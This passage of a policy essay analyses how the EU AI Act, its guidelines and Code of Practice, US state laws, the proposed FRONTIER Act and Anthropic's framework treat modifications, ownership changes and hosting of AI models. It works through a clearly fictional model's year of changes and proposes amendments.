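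The original provider must give the new one the information and technical access it needs, unless the original provider clearly said that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. But the Act does not seem to require the new provider to tell the original one about the change, so Larkfield might never learn that Tern 2 was ranking job applicants.

Article 25 works less well when nobody decides to change the purpose. In another of Schnurr's examples, a company gives all its employees a general assistant, and personnel staff start using it to summarize résumés and then to compare candidates. A strict reading of the article could turn thousands of ordinary employers into providers, while a lenient one would let the assistant become a hiring tool without any assessment. An AI agent could also start doing high-risk work on its own as part of a larger task. Schnurr wants the Commission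 to explain who would be responsible.

The definition can also miss harm caused by interactions between systems. Suppose a hospital uses one system to score patients' risk before surgery and another to raise an alarm if a patient gets worse afterwards. The alarm system sets its threshold partly from the risk score. A planned update makes the scores more accurate for elderly patients, but the alarm system was tested with the old scores and may now miss some emergencies. Neither system has clearly had a substantial modification, and the hospital would have to test them together to find the problem.

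From December 2, 2027, some organizations that use high-risk AI systems will have to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before using it and update the assessment if relevant facts change (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The European Commission is taking comments on a template for these assessments until January 15, 2027.

The July amendments contain another trigger, for systems already on sale. If a provider lawfully sells at least one unit before the high-risk rules apply, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. A company could therefore launch a hiring tool in November 2027 and then avoid improving it. The grace period spares companies from replacing systems already in use, but because it has no end date, it also gives companies a reason to leave known faults in the design.

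### When changing a general-purpose model creates new duties

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a developer's own updates very differently from changes made by others. If the original developer updates a model, it still counts as the same model, from the start of its main training run until the end of its use. Larkfield would therefore not have a new model under these guidelines, however much it retrained Tern 2.

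This stops a developer from avoiding duties by calling a new model an update. The developer must keep its documentation current throughout the model's life. If the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when total training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, the developer must also assess and reduce its risks continuously. The Commission expects more thorough work at regular intervals and before key decisions. But no update needs permission, so the developer decides whether the latest assessment is good enough.

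A developer whose further training takes a model past 10^25 FLOP must notify the Commission within two weeks. The developer can argue that the model doesn't pose systemic risk despite passing this threshold. If the Commission agrees but the facts behind its decision later change substantially, the developer must notify it again, and the Commission can reverse the decision. This power to reverse is the closest the rules for general-purpose models come to reopening an approval.

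Another company that modifies the model becomes a provider too if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission judges this case by case, but generally presumes a significant change when the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The new provider's duties cover only its modification. The one-third test never applies to the original developer, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025).

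Suppose a developer trained an open-weight model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP. The line for anyone else who modifies it is:

(6 × 10^24) / 3 = 2 × 10^24 FLOP

A medical software company fine-tunes the model on clinical notes with 5 × 10^22 FLOP and sells the result. It has used less than 1 percent of the original compute, so it is not presumed to be the provider of a new model. Another company retrains the model in several languages with 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, or about 42 percent of the original compute. That company is presumed to be the provider of a new model and has to document what it changed.

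Modifiers often don't know the original figure. If they can't estimate it either, Freshfields explains, they should use a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other. For the medical software company, the line would then be:

10^23 / 3 ≈ 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP

The same fine-tuning, at 5 × 10^22 FLOP, now exceeds the threshold. The original developer could spare its customers this problem by publishing how much compute it used to train the model, and the Commission should require this.

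The Commission had first considered a fixed threshold of about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission Consultation on Draft General Purpose AI Guidelines*. That would have covered far more fine-tuning. The relative threshold spares small companies, but it rises with the size of the model. For Tern 2 it is about 6.7 × 10^25 FLOP, so an outside company could add more than six times the compute at which a model is presumed to pose a systemic risk and stay below the threshold.

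Compute is a weak measure of capability, and removing a model's safeguards takes very little compute. The case-by-case test could cover someone who removes the refusals from an open model, because that may significantly change its systemic risk. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* says modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they use more than a third of the original compute. A small modifier who reads that will reasonably conclude it has no duties.

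### New owners and hosts in the EU

The AI Act does not require consent when someone buys an AI developer or a copy of its weights. The Act's duties apply to whoever counts as the provider, so a buyer can take control of the developer without showing that it has competent safety staff.

A purchase can change who supervises a system, though. The July amendments give the Commission's AI Office exclusive supervision of a system built on a general-purpose model when the same corporate group provides both, with some exceptions. If Larkfield bought a German company whose hiring tool ran on Tern 2, supervision of the tool would normally move from a German authority to the AI Office. Buying a company just to change regulators would be expensive, but an authority that loses supervision after a purchase should at least pass its open cases to the new one.

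How a model is hosted matters even less. A developer has the same duties whether it offers its model through its own servers or as a download, and wherever the company is based. Moving Tern 2 to a new data center would not trigger a review, although the developer of a model with systemic risk must keep the model and its physical infrastructure secure. A cloud company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it sells the system under its own name, but not if it only hosts it.

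### California, New York and Illinois

California and New York require developers to publish a report by the time they deploy a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. In New York, the report must state the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on them. Developers with at least $500 million in revenue the previous year must also include summaries of their risk assessments. Neither state has to approve the report.

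Large developers also decide what "substantially modified" means. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a large developer must include its criteria for this in its published safety framework. The FRONTIER Act would copy this approach, with the same weakness. A smaller developer does not have to publish a framework, so outsiders may not learn which test it applied.

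New York is better able to fix this because its Department of Financial Services can write rules to carry out the law. California's agency has no comparable general power. The California Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update some of SB 53's definitions, with its first report due by January 1, 2027, but only the legislature can adopt the recommendations. The definitions it reviews include "frontier model", which counts later fine-tuning toward the threshold of 10^26 FLOP, but not "substantially modified".

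New York also requires large developers to file a statement of their owners and contacts. They must renew it every two years, or sooner if ownership passes to someone else or the details change materially. As in the FRONTIER Act, developers have to notify the government but don't need its consent, and the penalty for failing to file is only $1,000 a day. Companies that only host or license someone else's model don't count as frontier developers. The duty to report critical incidents covers stolen weights only if the theft leads to death or injury, so a developer that discovers a theft before anyone is hurt might not have to report it under this law.

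Illinois relies less on the developer's own judgment. CSIS notes that California and New York both considered mandatory outside evaluation and dropped it, while Illinois kept it. Illinois will require large developers to have an outside audit every year, whether or not they have called any change substantial. But if a developer weakened a filter in February, an auditor might not ask about it until the following winter, and by then the developer could have changed the filter several more times.

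### Enforcement and guidance up to December 2026

No regulator appears to have published a decision on whether a particular change was a substantial modification or crossed the one-third threshold. This is unsurprising because the EU's high-risk rules do not apply yet, and the Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models only in August.

Uuk reports that the Commission has started by asking OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents, including how they changed their risk assessments and security in response. These questions test the duty to keep assessments current, although incidents prompted them rather than a modification. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

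In an open letter described by Uuk, The Future Society and other groups say they want the EU to be able to check developers' claims about compute and test results, because the strictest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. This problem would affect any modification case. For the one-third rule, an official would have to check both the modifier's compute figure and the original developer's.

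In June the Commission's AI Office was still preparing its guidelines on substantial modification. Schnurr suggests borrowing from draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products that defines the term in much the same way. Under that draft, officials would ask whether a software update creates a new route of attack, or makes a known risk more likely or more damaging. The draft includes worked examples of updates that count as substantial modifications and updates that don't. Questions like these would be a much better test of changes to Tern 2's tools and filters than a count of FLOP.

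Schnurr also suggests that the AI Office could periodically check whether a series of small updates has added up to a substantial modification, but warns that this would mean more work for companies. The extra work seems justified for systems that change every few weeks. The first conformity assessment already provides a fixed version to compare them with, but the Act sets no date for the comparison.

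*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) lists how detailed safety frameworks should be among the choices California still has to make. For changes to a model, whether the law has any effect depends on that detail, because an official can check a promise to report whenever a filter's block rate falls by 2 percentage points, but not a promise to report "material changes".

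## One model's year of changes under four sets of rules

Applying several sets of rules to the same changes makes it easier to see how much depends on wording like "material changes." Larkfield AI's next model, Tern 3, is fictional, like Tern 2, and its test scores are invented. A regulator approves it on January 1, 2028. It starts with fewer tools and simpler access than Tern 2 so that each change can be examined separately.

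| Feature | Tern 3 on January 1, 2028 |
|---|---|
| Training compute | 3 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Safeguards | Trained refusals, plus cyber and biology filters on every request |
| Tools | None |
| Computing time | At most 50,000 tokens per answer |
| Users | Any adult with an account, and businesses that build products on it |
| Holder | Larkfield AI, a private company that runs the model in its own US data centers |
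| Hacking ability | Solves 30 percent of the regulator's test tasks |

Nine changes follow during the year:

1. In January, Larkfield corrects a misspelled word in the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation.
2. In March, it trains the model further on computer code with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, or 2 percent of the original compute. The hacking score rises to 42 percent.
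3. In April, it adds a browser and an environment for running code. The score rises to 55 percent.
4. In May, it raises the limit on computing time to 500,000 tokens per answer. The score rises to 64 percent.
5. In June, it gives 40 vetted security firms a version that refuses far fewer hacking requests.
6. In September, a customer turns the model into a product that decides which emergency patients see a doctor first. The weights stay the same.
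7. In October, a Japanese cloud company starts running copies of the model in Tokyo. Larkfield keeps control of the filters and usage logs.
8. In November, a larger company buys all of Larkfield.
9. In December, the new owner publishes the weights.

The first two sets of rules are the FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, and Anthropic's June framework. In this example, both are in force as law, and Larkfield exceeds all their size thresholds.

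The third set of rules is the EU's AI Act with its guidelines. Larkfield has also signed the EU's Code of Practice, which developers can voluntarily follow to meet their duties under the Act. The relevant part is the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which covers models with systemic risk.

The fourth set of rules has four levels and is modeled on the FDA's rule for drug changes. Larkfield needs approval for a change that weakens a safeguard, puts copies beyond its control, or raises the hacking score more than 5 points above that of the last version officials fully examined. For lesser changes it must give notice, either 30 days ahead or afterwards, and for the smallest it only has to keep a record.

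### The outcome of each change

Each cell in the table gives the main duty that the change triggers, excluding reports that are due anyway, such as six-monthly ones. "New approval" means an official or a certifying body must agree first. A notice goes to the regulator, a publication is available to everyone, and a record stays with the company unless an official asks for it. "Open" means the wording of the rules supports more than one answer, and the cell shows the more likely one.

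| Change | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's framework | EU rules and Code | Four-level rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Spelling correction | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Record |
| 2. Further training | Nothing (open) | Publication | Notice | New approval |
| 3. Browser and code tools | Publication | Publication | Notice | New approval |
| 4. Ten times the computing time | Nothing (open) | Publication (open) | Notice | New approval |
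| 5. Weaker refusals for security firms | Publication (open) | Nothing | Notice (open) | New approval |
| 6. Medical triage product | Nothing | Nothing | New approval, for the customer | Nothing |
| 7. Foreign hosting | Nothing (open) | Record | Record (open) | Notice |
| 8. Purchase of Larkfield | Notice | Nothing | Nothing | Notice |
| 9. Publication of the weights | Publication | Publication | Notice | New approval |

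The FRONTIER Act has the most open cells because its trigger is a change in how a developer deploys a model rather than in what the model can do. The June version for security firms looks more like a new way of deploying the model, so Larkfield would probably have to report it. But if the firms had to keep the arrangement confidential for security reasons, Larkfield could send the report to the Under Secretary and delay publishing it.

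Anthropic's framework would not require a system card for the June version, because it requires one only for models on general access and Larkfield gave this version only to 40 vetted firms. The firms would have to protect their access against theft and misuse, but Larkfield would not have to announce that it had given them a less guarded model. Anthropic's own Mythos 5 is also the kind of model this rule doesn't cover.

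All the EU notices come from one rule in the Code. A developer must update its risk report on a model if it has reasonable grounds to think its case for accepting the model's risks no longer holds. The Code's examples include further training, additional tools and more computing time, which match changes 2, 3 and 4. If the developer makes the change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment and report before releasing the change. It then has five business days to give the EU's AI Office access to the report. Officials may therefore first read about a change after customers have it, and the developer does not need their approval.

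Only the EU rules cover the triage product. The AI Act lists sorting emergency patients as a high-risk purpose, so the customer becomes the provider of a high-risk system, according to the European Commission's *Article 25*, which gives the Act's text as amended in July 2026. Triage software will usually also be a medical device that needs a certificate from an outside body. If the product only summarized notes for a nurse, the customer might be able to classify it as preparatory work and avoid the high-risk duties, although Schnurr notes that the authorities can overrule that classification.

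The July amendments also require Larkfield to give the customer technical documentation, explain the system's known limitations and failure modes, and provide access for testing. Larkfield can avoid these duties by ruling out high-risk uses. But Article 25 separately requires companies that supply models for high-risk systems to agree in writing on what help they will give, and Schnurr points out that this requirement has no such exception.

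### The three hardest cells

The first is foreign hosting under the FRONTIER Act. The bill gives "releasing a model weight" as an example of a substantial modification, and its definition of "deploy" includes making a model available to a third party for copying. Larkfield has given the cloud company a full copy of the weights, so on this reading Larkfield must publish a report.

But "releasing" normally means making weights public, and the cloud company only runs the model on Larkfield's behalf. Another part of the bill lets the Under Secretary order an extra assessment after a substantial modification to a developer's "model, system, or operations". A new host fits "operations" well, which suggests the drafters could have covered hosting in the reporting duty if they had wanted to. Larkfield therefore probably has nothing to report. The Under Secretary could still order an assessment, but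 only after learning of the move some other way.

Giving the model more computing time is hard to classify under Anthropic's framework because the model itself is unchanged. The framework requires a system card "when deploying a covered model for general access" if the model is materially more capable than any the developer has deployed before. Larkfield could argue that it deployed Tern 3 in January and changed only a setting in May. However, the framework's introduction to this rule also calls for a system card when a developer adds "a major new capability". The rule exists to reveal changes like a 9-point rise in hacking ability, so the better reading is that Larkfield must publish a system card.

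Larkfield could avoid the question by making small changes, because the framework compares each model with those the developer has already deployed, not with the last one an evaluator examined. It could reach almost the same limit in 24 increases of 10 percent, and perhaps none of them would make the model "materially" more capable than the version before it.

Whether the weaker refusals require a notice under the EU rules depends on what Larkfield wrote in its first report in January. The Code requires developers to consider versions of a model with few or no safeguards, so that report may already have argued that vetted firms could safely use one. If it did, Larkfield's safety case would still hold after the June change. But Tern 3 started with filters on every request, and the case presumably relied on them, so a notice is more likely.

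Developers therefore have a reason to describe future changes broadly at the start, as they do with high-risk systems. The Code already calls for them to outline how they intend to develop the model over the next six months.

Larkfield might also call the June release a test. Schnurr writes that developers often give selected business customers a private preview of a new version to get feedback. The AI Act has a regulated route for testing high-risk systems in real-world conditions, but apparently none for general-purpose models, so it is unclear when a preview becomes a release. If the 40 firms pay for access and the arrangement has no end date, Larkfield would find it hard to defend calling the release a test.

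### Gaps and burdens

The spelling correction is the only trivial change of the nine. The other eight could affect how much harm the model does, or who can prevent it. A set of rules misses one of these eight if it requires nothing or only a record, because the change then triggers no report to the regulator or the public.

One trivial change is not enough to compare burdens, so suppose Larkfield makes three more. It uses another 2 percent of the original compute to teach Tern 3 Danish, gives the model a calculator, and moves its head office across town.

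| Rule set | Serious changes missed, out of 8 | Range, depending on the open cells | Trivial changes burdened, out of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | 4 | 1 to 5 | 1 |
| Anthropic's framework | 4 | 4 to 5 | 0 |
| EU rules and Code | 2 | 1 to 3 | 1 |
| Four-level rule | 1 | 1 | 4 |

Under the FRONTIER Act, the office move is the only change that would burden Larkfield. Developers have to register their main address, so Larkfield would probably have to renew its registration by the day it moved. It would have no clear duty to report that further training had raised the model's hacking score from 30 to 42 percent.

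The EU rules would create little work for Larkfield, which would only have to add the Danish training to its documentation. The four-level rule would require it to act on all four trivial changes. Larkfield would report the Danish training and the calculator after testing them, and record the spelling correction and the office move.

The main drawback of the four-level rule is that it requires five new approvals. If each review took 60 days and they ran one after another, Larkfield would spend 300 days of the year waiting. It could reduce this to 180 days by combining the training, tools and computing time in a single application.

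The rule also has an unfair advantage because its limits were chosen for this example, with the nine changes already known, and no legislature has had to negotiate them. The American texts deal only with catastrophic risks, so counting the triage product against them is a little harsh. The FDA regulates much medical software and might review the product anyway.

The EU's good result depends heavily on Larkfield having signed the Code, which is voluntary. Meta, for example, declined to sign it in July 2025. If Larkfield had not signed, the European Commission's guidelines would still require it to assess risks continuously, but not to send officials a new report whenever a model changes. The five EU notices in the table would generally become records, and the number of missed changes would rise from two to seven.

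Rules that catch a change can't always stop it, which matters most when the new owner publishes the weights. Under the FRONTIER Act, the owner could publish the required report at the same time as the weights. Under Anthropic's framework, an agency could fine the developer or bar it from releasing further models until it corrected a violation. In extreme cases, the agency could require the developer to restrict access to a model already in use, but by then people would have downloaded the weights. The EU Code requires the developer to finish an assessment before the release but lets the developer decide whether to go ahead. Only the four-level rule requires an official to decide before the weights are public.

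### One amendment to each

Congress could close most of the gaps in the FRONTIER Act by defining substantial modification as any change to a model's weights, safeguards, tools, computing limits, users or hosts, unless the developer shows that the change does not materially increase catastrophic risk. Larkfield would then have to report the further training, the extra computing time and the foreign host, and it would clearly have to report the weaker refusals too. The Act would miss only one change, the triage product, instead of four. Larkfield would also have to assess a change before deciding not to report it.

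Anthropic's framework already has a good trigger for gains in capability. Its gaps mostly concern the people and companies around the model, so the most useful addition would be a duty to notify the agency before anyone new owns the developer, hosts the model or gets a version with weaker safeguards. This duty would cover the June version, the cloud company and the purchase, again leaving only the triage product uncovered.

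In the EU, legislators could write the Code's rule on updating risk reports into the AI Act and add new owners and new hosts to the rule's list of reasons for an update. This would reduce the number of missed changes from two to none for a developer that has signed the Code, and from seven to none for one that hasn't.

The four-level rule doesn't cover the triage product because, like the drug rule, it applies only to the original maker. The remedy is to borrow from Article 25 and require a customer to get its own approval when it builds a product for a sensitive purpose. The law would have to list those purposes. Otherwise even furniture shops with shopping assistants might need to apply, and the regulator would have far more applicants than the few frontier developers it was set up to supervise.
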